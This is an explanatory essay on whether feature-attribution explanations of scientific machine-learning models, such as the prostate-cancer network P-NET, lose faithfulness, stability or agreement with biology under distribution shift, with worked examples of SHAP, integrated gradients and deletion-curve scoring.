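# Does explanation reliability fall when scientific models face data outside their training distribution?

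## What is an explanation of a scientific model, and when are data outside its training distribution?

Scientists in fields such as genomics, medicine and climate research train machine-learning models to predict things they can measure, such as whether a tumour is advanced, how strongly a cell expresses a gene, or how much rain will fall. Many also hope to learn from the model, because if it predicts well, whatever its predictions depend on may be a clue to how the tumour or the climate works. An explanation is an account of what a model's prediction depends on. Researchers get one by applying a separate method to the trained model, or by inspecting a model whose structure has a scientific meaning. The most common kind is a feature attribution, which gives each input feature (a gene, a pixel, a sea-surface temperature) a score for its contribution to a prediction.

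Researchers also apply models to data unlike the data they were trained on, such as data from patients at another hospital, plants of another variety or a warmer decade. Any such difference is called a distribution shift. Machine learning researchers often study how these shifts affect accuracy, but few experiments directly test how they affect explanations.

The prostate-cancer model P-NET shows why a model's accuracy and the quality of its explanations can differ. In *Biologically informed deep neural network for prostate cancer discovery*, Elmarakeby, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained and tested it on the mutations and gene-copy changes of 1,013 tumours. These included 680 primary tumours and 333 castration-resistant ones, which had kept growing under hormone-lowering treatment. The team then ranked the genes by importance. Known drivers of the disease such as *AR*, *PTEN* and *TP53*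 ranked high, as did a less expected gene, *MDM4*. Researchers use rankings like this one to choose which genes to study in the laboratory. This team chose *MDM4* and found that disabling it cut the viability of four prostate-cancer cell lines by about 50 to 80%.

P-NET was also tested on two cohorts of outside patients, where it correctly classified 73% of the primary tumours and 80% of the metastatic ones. This tested only the predictions, because the importance scores came from test samples in the original collection. The outside predictions also came from two models retrained on balanced subsamples of that collection, so the network tested was apparently not quite the one that produced the importance ranking.

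Suppose a new hospital adopts such a model and it sorts the tumours there as well as it did before. The gene ranking could still mislead. The ranking might change with the new patients, because importance scores depend on the samples as well as on the model. The scoring method might compare the new patients with an average patient from the old hospitals. Or the model might depend on a gene that only rises and falls with the real driver, and a different gene would have worked just as well. For example, *Cell cycle correlated genes dictate the prognostic power* cites a comparison of five breast-cancer gene lists on the same data, in which four predicted future metastases about equally well with almost no genes in common.

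Hajjar, Aldabbagh and Albaradei (2025), in *Interpretable Multi-Cancer Early Detection Using SHAP-Based Machine Learning on Tumor-Educated Platelet RNA*, compared gene rankings between cohorts. They built seven classifiers to detect cancer from the RNA in blood platelets, using 2,018 samples, and tested them on a second collection of 255. The classifiers separated cancer from control samples about as well in the second collection, and nine of the fifteen top-ranked genes reappeared. Hajjar and colleagues read this as a sign of reproducibility. But the loss of the other six genes is hard to interpret without knowing how many would drop out if someone repeated the analysis within the first collection. The shift may also have been mild, because the two collections seem to have a common origin. The second originally held 285 samples, and the team removed 30 that were also in the first.

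### How researchers compute explanations

Write $F(x)$ for the prediction of a model $F$ on an input $x$ with features $x_1, \dots, x_n$.

The simplest attribution is the input gradient, $\partial F/\partial x_i$, the rate at which the prediction changes when feature $i$ changes slightly. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates the gradient's main weakness with a one-variable network, $F(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The prediction rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and stays there. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ is the only reason the prediction is 1. Likewise, a gene can get a score of zero if its expression is so high that a little more doesn't change the prediction.

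Their remedy, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0 in the example above, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second half. The score is then $2 \times \tfrac12 = 1$, exactly the rise in the prediction. In general, the scores of all features add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. However, somebody has to choose the baseline. A black image is a natural choice for photographs, but gene expression data and temperature maps have no equally obvious value for "absent".

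Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, adapted them to model predictions under the name SHAP. Let $v(S) = E[F(z) \mid z_S = x_S]$ be the prediction one would expect knowing only the features in the set $S$. The score of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

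where $N$ is the set of all $n$ features. In words: reveal the features one at a time, note how far the expected prediction moves when feature $i$ arrives, and average over every possible order.

For a linear model with independent features, the formula simplifies to $\phi_i = w_i(x_i - E[x_i])$, where $w_i$ is the feature's weight and $E[x_i]$ is its average. Suppose a gene has weight 2 and a patient's expression of it is 5. If the average in the old hospitals is 3, the gene scores 4. If an analyst instead uses the average from the new hospital, where it is 5, the gene scores 0, even though the model and the patient are the same. Readers can therefore compare two SHAP rankings only if they know which patients each average was computed from.

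Two methods can also disagree without either being wrong. For $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,3)$, Sundararajan and colleagues show that integrated gradients assign the whole effect to $x_1$, while the Shapley approach gives each feature half. They call a preference between the two answers somewhat subjective. They are also concerned that the Shapley calculation runs the model on mixtures of the input and the baseline. Some mixtures may look like nothing in the training data, and they speculate that this produces artefacts. An explanation method can therefore run a model on unfamiliar inputs even when the input being explained is ordinary.

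For models that take DNA as input, researchers often use in silico mutagenesis. They replace the letter at position $i$ with another letter $b$, run the model again and record the change, $F(x^{i\to b}) - F(x)$. *Applying interpretable machine learning in computational biology* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) groups this method with SHAP among those that perturb the input. A sequence of 200 letters needs 600 extra runs, because each letter has three alternatives. The scores describe only single changes. If a sequence contains two copies of a protein's binding site and either copy is enough, altering one may not change the output, and both would then look unimportant.

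The internal nodes of a visible neural network have meanings fixed in advance. In P-NET, the nodes stand for genes and pathways (groups of molecules that work together in the cell), and two nodes are connected only if a pathway database lists the connection. The output of a layer is $y = f[(M * W)^{T}x + b]$, where $W$ holds the weights, $M$ is a mask of zeros and ones that removes every connection missing from the database, $b$ is a constant offset, and $f$ is a function that keeps values between −1 and 1. The mask leaves about 71,000 weights, compared with more than 270 million in a fully connected network with the same nodes.

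Elmarakeby and colleagues scored the nodes with DeepLIFT, which takes the difference between the network's output for a sample and its output for a reference input, and divides it among the nodes of a layer. If $C_i^{s}$ is node $i$'s share for sample $s$, the node's overall importance is $C_i = \big|\sum_s C_i^{s}\big|$, with a reduction for nodes that have unusually many connections. Because the absolute value is taken after the sum, positive and negative shares cancel. For example, a node whose share is +1 for every advanced tumour and −1 for every primary one has an importance of 0 in a cohort of 50 advanced and 50 primary tumours, but 60 in a cohort of 20 advanced and 80 primary. A change in the mix of patients can therefore reorder the ranking even if the node's share for each type of tumour stays the same.

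In most networks, the internal nodes have no assigned meaning, so researchers have turned to sparse autoencoders to interpret them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's internal activity $h$ (a list of numbers) as a combination of a few learned features. In a standard version, the features are $z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e)$ and the reconstruction is $\hat h = W_d z + b_d$. Training minimises $\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1$, where the first term penalises reconstruction error and the second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero. A researcher then collects the inputs for which one entry of $z$ is large and names the feature after what they share, perhaps the binding site of a certain protein. Because the autoencoder has its own training data, new data may be outside its training distribution as well as that of the model it describes.

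### When data count as outside the training distribution

Data are in-distribution when they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) when they don't. Data the model hasn't seen can still be in-distribution. For example, the tumours that Elmarakeby and colleagues set aside to test P-NET were new to the model but came from the same collection as the training tumours. Zhan and Wu (2026), in *From reference-genome prediction to causal generalization*, make this point about models that predict gene regulation from plant DNA. Researchers usually test these models on randomly held-out stretches of the same reference genome, which measures interpolation in a familiar setting.

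Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) define distribution shift in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* as any case where the training and test distributions differ ($p_{\text{train}} \neq p_{\text{test}}$), and they classify it by which part of the distribution changes. Here $p(x)$ is the distribution of inputs and $p(y)$ is the distribution of outcomes.

In covariate shift, the input distribution $p(x)$ changes while $p(y\mid x)$, the relation of outcome to input, stays the same. One example is a new haplotype, which is the version of a stretch of DNA that an individual or variety carries. If a model is trained on one reference plant, another variety may have insertions and rearrangements that the reference lacks, even if cells in both turn a given sequence into gene activity by the same rules.

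In label shift, $p(y)$ changes while $p(x\mid y)$ stays the same. A third of the tumours in the P-NET collection were castration-resistant. A clinic that mostly sees new patients would have a smaller share, though its advanced tumours might look like those anywhere else. This kind of change moved the invented node from 0 to 60.

Concept shift is a change in $p(y\mid x)$. Applying a model to a new tissue can cause it, because leaf and root cells carry the same DNA but use it differently. Zhan and Wu also give the example of *FLOWERING LOCUS C*, a plant gene that prolonged cold represses without altering its sequence. A model whose only input is DNA has to make the same prediction before and after the cold.

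A new assay, or measuring procedure, is harder to classify. Zhan and Wu call this label shift, a term they use for a change in the measurement process. Their example is switching between reporter assays, which measure the activity of a DNA fragment outside its chromosome, and measurements of the same DNA in its natural place. The input stays the same but the outcome is a different quantity, so this is closer to concept shift under Yang and colleagues' definitions.

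Real shifts tend to combine several changes. A new hospital may have older patients, fewer advanced cases and a different sequencing machine. Researchers therefore often use the term "environment" for a group of data collected under one set of conditions, such as one hospital, region or species. A spurious feature predicts the outcome in the training data but has no stable link to it in other environments. For example, a trace of the sequencing machine would be spurious if the training hospitals happened to run most of their advanced tumours on the same machine.

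### Three senses of reliability

"Reliable" can mean at least three things when people apply it to an explanation, and a shift need not affect them alike.

Faithfulness is how correctly an explanation reports what the model uses. If a tumour classifier depends mainly on the sequencing machine, a faithful explanation ranks the machine first. Chen and colleagues define faithfulness this way and report that no method performs best across the benchmarks they survey. Elsewhere in the article, they use the word for agreement with prior biological knowledge, which is a different property. Faithfulness is hard to test because nobody knows in advance what a large network uses.

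Stability is how little an explanation changes when it shouldn't, for instance after a trivial change to the input or after retraining the model from different random starting weights. It can be poor even on data like the training data. *Consistency of feature attribution in deep learning architectures for multi-omics* describes networks in which molecules with top SHAP scores in one training run sometimes ranked below the median in another. *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* and *Expanding P-NET, a multi-purpose biologically informed deep learning framework* examine P-NET for this problem. *Can Survival Prediction Be Improved By Merging Gene Expression Data Sets?* found little or no overlap between the top 100 genes from different breast-cancer data sets. Two well-known markers, *ESR1* and *GATA3*, were in the top 100 from one data set but not from two others.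 A shift between the data sets might explain this, but so might ordinary instability.

Scientific agreement is how well an explanation matches independent knowledge of the system. For example, *Verifying explainability of a deep learning tissue classifier trained on RNA-seq data* compared the genes with the highest SHAP scores to a reference list of genes whose expression differs significantly between tissues. Some of the high-scoring genes were not on the list, and the paper suggests that the classifier may have picked up subtler signals. That's possible, but the same mismatch would appear if the scores were wrong. Agreement is also easy to overstate, and Chen and colleagues warn against showing only the examples in which an explanation matches known biology.

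An invented example shows how much the three can differ. Suppose gene A drives a cancer and also switches on gene B, which does not affect the cancer, so that A and B have equal expression in every sample from the training hospitals. Gene C is unrelated to the cancer. A model that uses only B, $F = x_B$, predicts as well in those hospitals as one that uses only A. Which of the two a researcher gets depends on chance during training, and in this example it is the B-model.

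- The input gradient puts all the weight on B. That is faithful. It isn't stable, since retraining may produce the A-model and put all the weight on A, and it disagrees with the biology.
- A ranking of genes by average expression puts C first, because C happens to be abundant. This ranking never involves the model, so retraining can't disturb it. It is stable and fails on the other two counts.
- A careless estimate from too few random samples puts A first on one attempt and C first on the next. If the researcher publishes the first attempt, the result agrees with the biology, and it is neither faithful nor stable.

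SHAP values computed exactly with the formula above can be stable under retraining but unfaithful to the model. If a patient has $x_A = x_B = 3$ and the average for both genes is 1, the B-model's prediction is 2 above average. Because B can be inferred from A, the two genes split the credit and score 1 each. They would also score 1 each under the A-model. The scores therefore don't change if retraining replaces one model with the other, but they give half the credit to gene A, which the B-model doesn't use.

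Now take a patient from a new hospital where A and B are no longer linked, with $x_A = 3$ and $x_B = 1$. The B-model's prediction is exactly average, yet SHAP values that still use the old hospitals' statistics are +1 for A and −1 for B. The absolute error is still one unit on each gene, but this patient has no real effect to divide between the genes, whereas the old patient did. Whether faithfulness fell therefore depends on how we measure it.

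### Two meanings of "biologically informed neural network"

The phrase "biologically informed neural network" (BINN) refers to two unrelated designs. In *Visible neural networks for multi-omics integration*, Selby, Jakhmola and colleagues (2025) review 86 papers on networks structured by pathways or similar databases. They treat the phrase largely as a synonym for "visible neural network", but note that other researchers, including Lagergren and colleagues, use it for something else.

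That other design is a network trained to obey a biological differential equation. It is a relative of the physics-informed neural network (PINN), which learns to satisfy a known equation as well as to fit data. Suppose $u(t)$ is the network's estimate of a tumour's size at time $t$, and a biologist believes that growth slows as the tumour nears a maximum size $K$. Training could then minimise

$$\sum_k \big(u(t_k) - y_k\big)^2 + \lambda \sum_j \Big(u'(t_j) - r\,u(t_j)\big(1 - u(t_j)/K\big)\Big)^2$$

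The first sum measures the misfit to the observed sizes $y_k$, and the second measures how badly $u$ violates the growth equation at chosen times. The training objective encodes the biology, and the internal nodes don't represent anything in particular. In some versions, researchers leave part of the equation unspecified and have the network estimate it from the data.

A pathway-structured network is explained by a ranking of genes and pathways, while the explanation of an equation-trained network is usually the equation itself, along with estimates of quantities such as the growth rate $r$. For a pathway-structured network, data outside the training distribution typically come from a new cohort or cell type. For an equation-trained network, they typically involve a later time or a starting size that the training data never covered.

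## What do reviews of the field say about explanations under distribution shift?

Several teams reviewing the field warn that explanations are unreliable, and one states outright that they get worse under distribution shift. Supporting this claim requires an experiment that scores the same explanations on familiar data and then on shifted data. The reviewers mostly cite experiments on other problems, such as the effect of retraining a model, and sometimes cite none. Two of the most thorough recent efforts, a 2025 review of visible neural networks and a 2026 mapping of 3,575 genomics papers, contain no comparison of explanations before and after a shift.

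### A claim about shift and its one citation

Shankar, Pan and colleagues (2025) write that post-hoc interpretability methods, which researchers apply to a model after training, suffer from "low fidelity under distribution shifts", where fidelity means faithfulness. Examples include integrated gradients and SHAP, as well as LIME, which runs the model on altered copies of an input and fits a simpler model to the results. They give interpretability one paragraph in a list of the limitations of current AI. The review covers neuroscience, artificial general intelligence and neuromorphic computing (hardware modelled on the brain), and it began as a project in a computational neuroscience course at the University of Georgia.

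Shankar and colleagues cite only *LLMs for Explainable AI* (Bilal, Ebert and Lin, 2025) for their claim about faithfulness under shift. That paper surveys how large language models can turn the output of other models into readable explanations. In their section on post-hoc methods, Bilal and colleagues write that a slight change in the input can alter an explanation significantly even when the prediction stays the same, but this concerns stability under small changes, not faithfulness under shift. They also note that a post-hoc method may pick out the relevant words in a spam email without revealing the computation behind the verdict. This is closer to faithfulness, but they present it as a limitation on any email, familiar or not. They report no measurement for either point.

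Even if a tiny change in the input can upset an explanation, a large change won't necessarily do more harm, as the one-variable network from the previous section shows. Its input gradient drops from 1 to 0 at $x=1$. If the training data lie between 0.9 and 1.1, moving an input from 0.99 to 1.01 changes the prediction by only 0.01 but changes the gradient completely. If the new data lie between 2 and 3, the gradient is 0 throughout that range, so small changes can't affect it. The shift has made the explanation more stable, though no more informative. A network with its bend somewhere else could show the opposite pattern, so we can only find out which case applies by testing on the shifted data.

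Shankar and colleagues may add to the confusion in the review's next paragraph, where they cite separate work to say that even mild covariate or concept shifts can reduce a network's performance. But a model can lose accuracy while an explanation still correctly describes what the model uses.

Shankar and colleagues only assert the claim, but it could still be true. For example, as the previous section explained, SHAP values computed with the old hospitals' statistics can credit a gene that has no effect on the new patient's prediction.

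### Reviews of pathway-structured networks

Selby and colleagues, who reviewed visible neural networks, have better evidence that explanations can be unreliable, but it comes from retraining. They searched for papers published from 2018 to 2024, screened 678 records, read 262 articles in full and included 86. One of their three research questions was whether the biological interpretations of these networks are robust to design decisions and reproducible across studies.

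Reviews of the field caution that small samples can make biology-inspired neural networks unstable, so that results change significantly with a different split into training and test data or different random starting weights. They cite Esser-Skala and Fortelny's *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks*. A new split shuffles samples within the same collection, and new starting weights don't change the data. The evidence therefore shows poor stability on familiar data, without any distribution shift.

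Selby and colleagues also report that the instability has been attributed to redundancy in biological networks. If two pathways share many genes, a neural network can send the same signal through either of them, so the strength of each connection varies between training runs. Some developers respond by switching off random nodes during training or by pruning redundant parts. DeepBINN's developers compare how pathways rank across random starts and claim this gives a robust set of biomarkers.

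Retraining a model from different starting points is a sensible way to handle chance variation in training, but it may not help with a shift. A spurious feature, such as a trace left by the sequencing machine, is linked to the disease in the same way in every run, so it could rank high every time. The ranking would be stable but still mislead a scientist about the tumours.

Two other concerns in the review bear more directly on shift. First, many developers use the same public collections, particularly The Cancer Genome Atlas and Gene Expression Omnibus. Selby and colleagues note that this may make results easier to replicate, but that sampling biases in these collections raise questions about how well the models generalise. The biases raise the same question about explanations. If two teams both rank *AR* first using the same tumours, their agreement is weak evidence about tumours from elsewhere.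 Second, only 22 of the 86 papers compared their network with another biologically informed one.

Selby and colleagues are also concerned that pathway databases are incomplete, particularly for non-human and less-studied organisms, where curation is often automated and less robust. If a researcher rebuilt a network for such a species, its nodes might therefore have familiar pathway names but represent the wrong sets of genes. Explanations could plausibly get worse in a new environment this way, but Selby and colleagues do not measure how much worse.

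*Beyond the black box with biologically informed neural networks* (Selby, Sprang and colleagues, 2025), a shorter comment in *Nature Reviews Genetics*, describes these networks as designs that encode biological knowledge to improve both prediction and explainability. All four authors also worked on the longer review, so the comment isn't independent support. Explainability is also a weaker property than reliability. A node labelled "DNA repair" is easier to interpret than an unlabelled one, but its importance score can still be wrong.

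The earlier review by Wysocka, Wysocki and colleagues (2023), *A systematic review of biologically-informed deep learning models for cancer*, is useful mainly as history. The team screened 591 records on deep learning in cancer biology and selected 42 studies. They were optimistic that building prior knowledge into a model can improve its consistency, reliability and biological plausibility, and help it generalise. They support this with a general framework for adding knowledge to machine learning, which doesn't test explanations on new patients.

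Wysocka and colleagues also proposed a standard they call bio-centric interpretability. Under this standard, researchers should examine a model's architecture and outputs, then evaluate whether the results are biologically plausible by comparing them with existing knowledge. They may reject or flag any results that don't match.

Checking explanations against databases tests whether they agree with existing science, and this test could be badly misleading under distribution shift. Suppose a gene drives cancer in a population that earlier studies hardly sampled. A correct explanation would rank the gene high, but the check would flag it because the databases don't list the gene, while an explanation that repeated the old ranking would pass. The check is also partly circular when researchers use the same pathway database to build the network and to judge its explanations, because the database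 already limits which pathways the network can highlight.

### Disagreement and instability on familiar data

Chen and colleagues look at computational biology more widely, including models of DNA, gene expression and medical images. They warn against relying on a single explanation method, leaving its scores without a biological interpretation, and presenting only favourable cases.

The first warning has the most evidence. On gene expression data, different methods picked out different top genes for telling tissues apart. DeepLIFT's developers showed that some methods miss important DNA patterns when two proteins bind cooperatively. A single method can also give different scores if a researcher changes its baseline or repeats the analysis. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend using several methods with varied settings. Their example is Enformer, a model that predicts gene expression from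 DNA. Its developers compared input gradients with the effects of altering the sequence and with attention scores, which are weights inside the model that control how much one part of the sequence influences another.

Chen and colleagues report that researchers have found popular explanation methods, including SHAP and LIME, unstable when the input changes slightly, and that no method was the most stable on every data set. A scientist who picks a method because it did well on one data set might therefore get less stable explanations on another. However, comparing methods across data sets doesn't show how explanations of one model change when it moves from familiar data to new data.

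These results provide a baseline for judging the effect of shift. Suppose two explanation methods share only 8 of their top 20 genes on familiar tumours and 7 of 20 on tumours from a new hospital. Someone who saw only the second figure might blame the new hospital for the disagreement, though nearly all of it was already present on familiar tumours.

Chen and colleagues also say that faithfulness is hard to test. In most benchmarks, researchers plant a known rule in synthetic data and see whether the explanation recovers it, but such data may miss the complexity of real biology. When methods conflict, Chen and colleagues suggest comparing the explanations with real data or expert knowledge, and they recommend laboratory experiments when too little is known for that. Too little will often be known about a new species or a rare cell type, so experiments become more important as the data become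 less familiar.

### What 3,575 genomics papers checked

Researchers rarely run such experiments. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, mapped how genomics papers use and validate explanations. They searched Web of Science, a database of scientific literature, for papers whose abstracts combined terms related to explanations (such as "SHAP" or "feature importance"), molecular biology and machine learning. The search returned 3,575 papers published between 2010 and 2025.

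That is too many to read by hand, so the team gave the full texts to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, along with ten worked examples. For each paper, the model recorded:

- which explanation methods the researchers used, how many there were, and whether they justified the choice
- how they validated the explanations
- how many individual successes they presented, meaning cases where an explanation matched known biology
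- whether they reported any failures, and what these were

The model then went back to each paper to check and correct its answers.

In 86% of the papers, researchers used a single explanation method. In nearly half, they validated the explanations by judging by eye whether they made sense. Only 2.81%, or about 100 papers, included wet-lab validation, meaning experiments on cells or molecules. The tests of *MDM4* that followed P-NET's gene ranking are an example of such validation. Most papers presented one to three successes, typically without disclosing whether the researchers had looked at other cases.

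One author checked a random sample of 100 papers, and average agreement with the language model was 98%. Agreement was 100% on the number of methods, 99% on the reporting of failures, 97% on the number of successes and 96% on the type of validation. Zhou and colleagues write in the main text that the author verified the model's outputs, but in the appendix that the author labelled the papers by hand and then compared the labels. Labelling by hand first would be the stronger check, because someone who has seen the model's answer may be inclined to accept it.

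The 86% figure looks fairly secure, but the 2.81% figure for wet-lab validation is less so. A random sample of 100 papers should contain only about three with wet-lab validation, too few to test how well the model recognised them, and the 4% disagreement on validation type is larger than the 2.81%. The search could also have included papers without an explanation, because "attention mechanism" was a search term and many networks contain one simply to improve their predictions. Zhou and colleagues describe no step that removed such papers, and including them would make wet-lab validation look rarer than it is. Even if the true share were three times as high, more than 90% of papers would lack wet-lab validation.

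A more important limit of the mapping for the question of shift is that the language model did not record whether researchers had repeated an explanation on another cohort, cell type or species. For example, Hajjar and colleagues' comparison of gene rankings between two collections of platelet samples would have had no category of its own. Zhou and colleagues also grouped tests of faithfulness and consistency under "others". Their figures therefore mostly describe how researchers check scientific agreement, and can't be used to count how many of the 3,575 papers tested explanations under shift.

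Their instructions to the language model also show how hard it is to count failures. A paper did not count as reporting a failure if it presented an unexpected result as a novel finding. In one of the worked examples, SHAP highlighted genes with no known marker function in two rare cell types, and the researchers described the genes as potentially new discoveries. They may have been right, but when cells are unfamiliar, researchers have little independent knowledge for telling a discovery from an error, so failures could be especially easy to miss.

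Zhou and colleagues come closest to discussing distribution shift when they argue that accurate predictions don't guarantee good explanations. For instance, a model can predict well from the proportion of the letters G and C in a DNA sequence even if that proportion doesn't cause the outcome. Its explanations would then highlight the G and C content instead of the cause, and the model might fail in another species where the link doesn't hold.

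One paper concludes that accuracy and explanation quality are "orthogonal", which seems too strong. It audits explanations of protein-binding predictions only after establishing that the models predict reasonably well, since a model that has learned nothing offers little to explain. Its argument needs only the weaker claim that high accuracy isn't enough to ensure good explanations.

They also recommend that researchers test explanations across diverse conditions, such as confident and uncertain predictions, sequences rich in different letters, and different functional types of DNA (promoters and enhancers, for example). A researcher could follow this advice fully with data from a single genome.

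## How can a loss of explanation reliability be measured?

A direct test is to score a model's explanations the same way on familiar and shifted data, then compare the results. Choosing the score is the hard part. In *Unifying VXAI*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2026) found 362 publications that introduce or use measures of explanation quality, sorted the measures into 41 groups, and concluded that researchers still lack a common standard.

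Inspecting explanations cannot replace measuring their reliability. Dembinsky and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises a bird in a photograph. If the explanation highlights something other than the bird, the model may rely on the wrong part of the image, or the model may be sound and the explanation inaccurate. If the explanation highlights the bird, the model and the explanation may both be sound or both be wrong.

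### Holding out an environment

Suppose a team has tumour data from five hospitals. The basic test has four steps:

1. Train a model on four of the hospitals, but set some of their patients aside.
2. Explain the model's predictions for the patients set aside and for the patients at the fifth hospital, with the same method and the same settings.
3. Score both sets of explanations for faithfulness, stability or scientific agreement.
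4. Subtract the fifth hospital's score from the familiar score.

The team should choose the reference patients for step 2 in advance. In the worked SHAP example, the same gene in the same patient scored 4 or 0 depending on which hospital's average the analyst used.

One hospital may be unusual, so a leave-one-environment-out design repeats the test with each hospital held out in turn. This gives five differences instead of one, but they aren't independent because any two models share three training hospitals.

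Predictions for the fifth hospital's patients might also be hard to explain for reasons other than unfamiliarity, such as a noisy sequencing machine. To check, the team can train another model on the same number of patients, this time including some from the fifth hospital, and explain its predictions for that hospital's remaining patients. If the explanations for those patients score 0.6 under both models, unfamiliarity isn't the problem. If they score 0.8 under the new model and 0.6 under the original, unfamiliarity is probably the problem.

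Researchers can measure explanation reliability at several distances from the training data instead of just one. For example, a team could train a rainfall model on data from 1950 to 1980 and explain its predictions for each later decade. If reliability falls a little with each decade, a quirk of one decade is unlikely to be the cause. But instruments also improve over time, so changes in the data don't come from the climate alone. Adding known amounts of artificial noise avoids this problem but may create a shift unlike any that occurs in nature.

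### Scoring faithfulness with deletion curves

Researchers often test an explanation's faithfulness by removing the features it ranks highest and checking how the prediction changes. For example, *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) uses deletion and insertion scores to compare explanations of image classifiers.

Let $x^{(k)}$ be the input after replacing its $k$ highest-ranked features with baseline values, and let $D(k) = F(x^{(k)})$. Plotting $D(k)$ against $k$ gives the deletion curve. One way to compute the area under it, as a fraction of the original prediction, is

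$$A_{\text{del}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{D(k-1)+D(k)}{2F(x)}$$

A small area means that the prediction fell quickly, so the explanation put the influential features first.

For example, the model $F = 5x_1 + 3x_2 + x_3 + x_4$ ignores a fifth feature, $x_5$. Every baseline value is 0 and every input feature is 1, so the prediction starts at 10.

| Features deleted | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
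|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct ranking ($x_1$ first, $x_5$ last) | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reversed ranking ($x_5$ first, $x_1$ last) | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 0 |

The area is 0.26 for the correct ranking and 0.74 for the reversed one. Random rankings average 0.5.

An insertion curve starts from the baseline and restores the features in the same order, so a large area indicates a good ranking. In this additive model it adds no information to the deletion curve, because the correct ranking's insertion area is just $1 - 0.26 = 0.74$. The two curves can give different information when features interact. In the earlier example of a DNA sequence with two interchangeable binding sites, deleting one site doesn't change the prediction, but inserting one restores it fully.

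Comparing deletion areas across a shift can be misleading. Suppose the prediction for a new patient depends equally on all five features, $F = 2(x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 + x_5)$. Every ranking then has an area of 0.5, so a rise from 0.26 to 0.5 would look like a loss of faithfulness even though no better ranking exists. To avoid this mistake, a researcher would have to compare each area with the lowest area possible for that input. With five features, they could find it exactly by trying all 120 orderings, but thousands of genes have far too many orderings to try.

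Deletion curves use only the order of the features. A fidelity score described by Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, also uses the size of the attributions $\phi_i$:

$$\mu_F = \operatorname{corr}_S\Big(\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i,\; F(x) - F(x_{S\to\text{baseline}})\Big)$$

Here a researcher picks many sets of features $S$, removes each set in turn, and checks whether sets with a larger total attribution cause a larger drop. Trying every set takes too long, so Kiourti and colleagues used random sets.

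### Scoring stability and scientific agreement

To measure stability, researchers compare two explanations that ought to match. Spearman's rank correlation does this for whole rankings. If $d_i$ is the difference between feature $i$'s two ranks and there are no ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Top-$k$ overlap compares only the $k$ highest-ranked features in two explanations. If $T_k$ and $T_k'$ are these two sets of features, the overlap is $|T_k \cap T_k'|/k$.

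These scores can differ widely for the same pair of explanations. If two rankings of five features differ only in the order of the top two, the rank correlation is 0.9, the top-1 overlap is 0 and the top-2 overlap is 1. With 20,000 genes, thousands of irrelevant ones may have importance scores near zero and be ranked almost at random, which lowers the rank correlation even if both explanations agree on every gene that matters. Because the overlap depends on $k$, a team should choose $k$ before seeing the results.

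To measure scientific agreement, researchers need a set $C$ of known causes. One score is $|T_k \cap C|/k$, the share of the explanation's top $k$ features, $T_k$, that are in $C$. In real data, $C$ comes from earlier research and may be incomplete. In synthetic data, the researcher chooses the causes and can also create the shift, for example by adding a spurious feature that predicts the outcome in every training environment but not in the held-out one. Even then, a low score doesn't show that the explanation is unfaithful, because the model may have learned the spurious feature.

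### Separating the shift from ordinary noise

Explanations can disagree even on data from the training distribution, so a drop in reliability is meaningful only relative to that baseline disagreement.

Suppose a team trains ten models on the same patients with different random starting weights. For each familiar patient, the team compares the gene rankings from every pair of models, and the average rank correlation is 0.70. For patients at a new hospital, the average is 0.55. The models were already 0.30 short of perfect agreement on familiar patients, so only 0.15 of the 0.45 shortfall at the new hospital is associated with the shift.

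The team should also put an error bar on the 0.15, estimated by resampling models instead of pairs, because each of the ten models appears in nine of the 45 pairs. The comparison also can't show whether the models or the explanation method caused the extra disagreement. The ten models may really use different genes on unfamiliar patients, in which case the explanations may all be faithful.

Some explanation methods add noise of their own. Gan and colleagues show that two runs of LIME on the same image and network can highlight different regions. The noise floor should therefore include variation between repeated runs of the explanation method as well as between retrained models.

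Gan and colleagues also propose a test for which attributions stand out from noise. They add small random changes to an input, explain each altered copy, and count how often a feature's score exceeds a chosen threshold. If the feature's median score were at or below the threshold, each copy would have at most a 50% chance of exceeding it, and the chance of at least nine in ten copies doing so would be at most $11/1024$, or about 1%. Such a result is convincing for one gene, but a search through 20,000 genes could produce around 200 of them by chance.

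Another control is to compare explanations only for correct predictions, since a model that makes more mistakes after a shift may have different reasons for its outputs. Elangovan and Ting (2026) used this control in *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model* when studying how explanations change during training. They kept a chest X-ray only if all three networks classified it correctly at both stages of training, which left 2,430 of 3,354 images.

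Comparing explanations only for correctly classified patients could also introduce bias under shift. If a model classifies 90% of familiar patients correctly but only 60% of patients at a new hospital, the 60% may be those who most resemble the familiar patients. Explanations would then seem more reliable under shift than they are. Reporting results with and without the restriction would reveal this bias.

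### When the test creates its own unfamiliar data

A deeper problem with deletion tests is that they can create inputs unlike anything in the training data. If most of a photograph's pixels are greyed out, the prediction may fall because the image is unfamiliar to the model, even if the missing pixels held little information.

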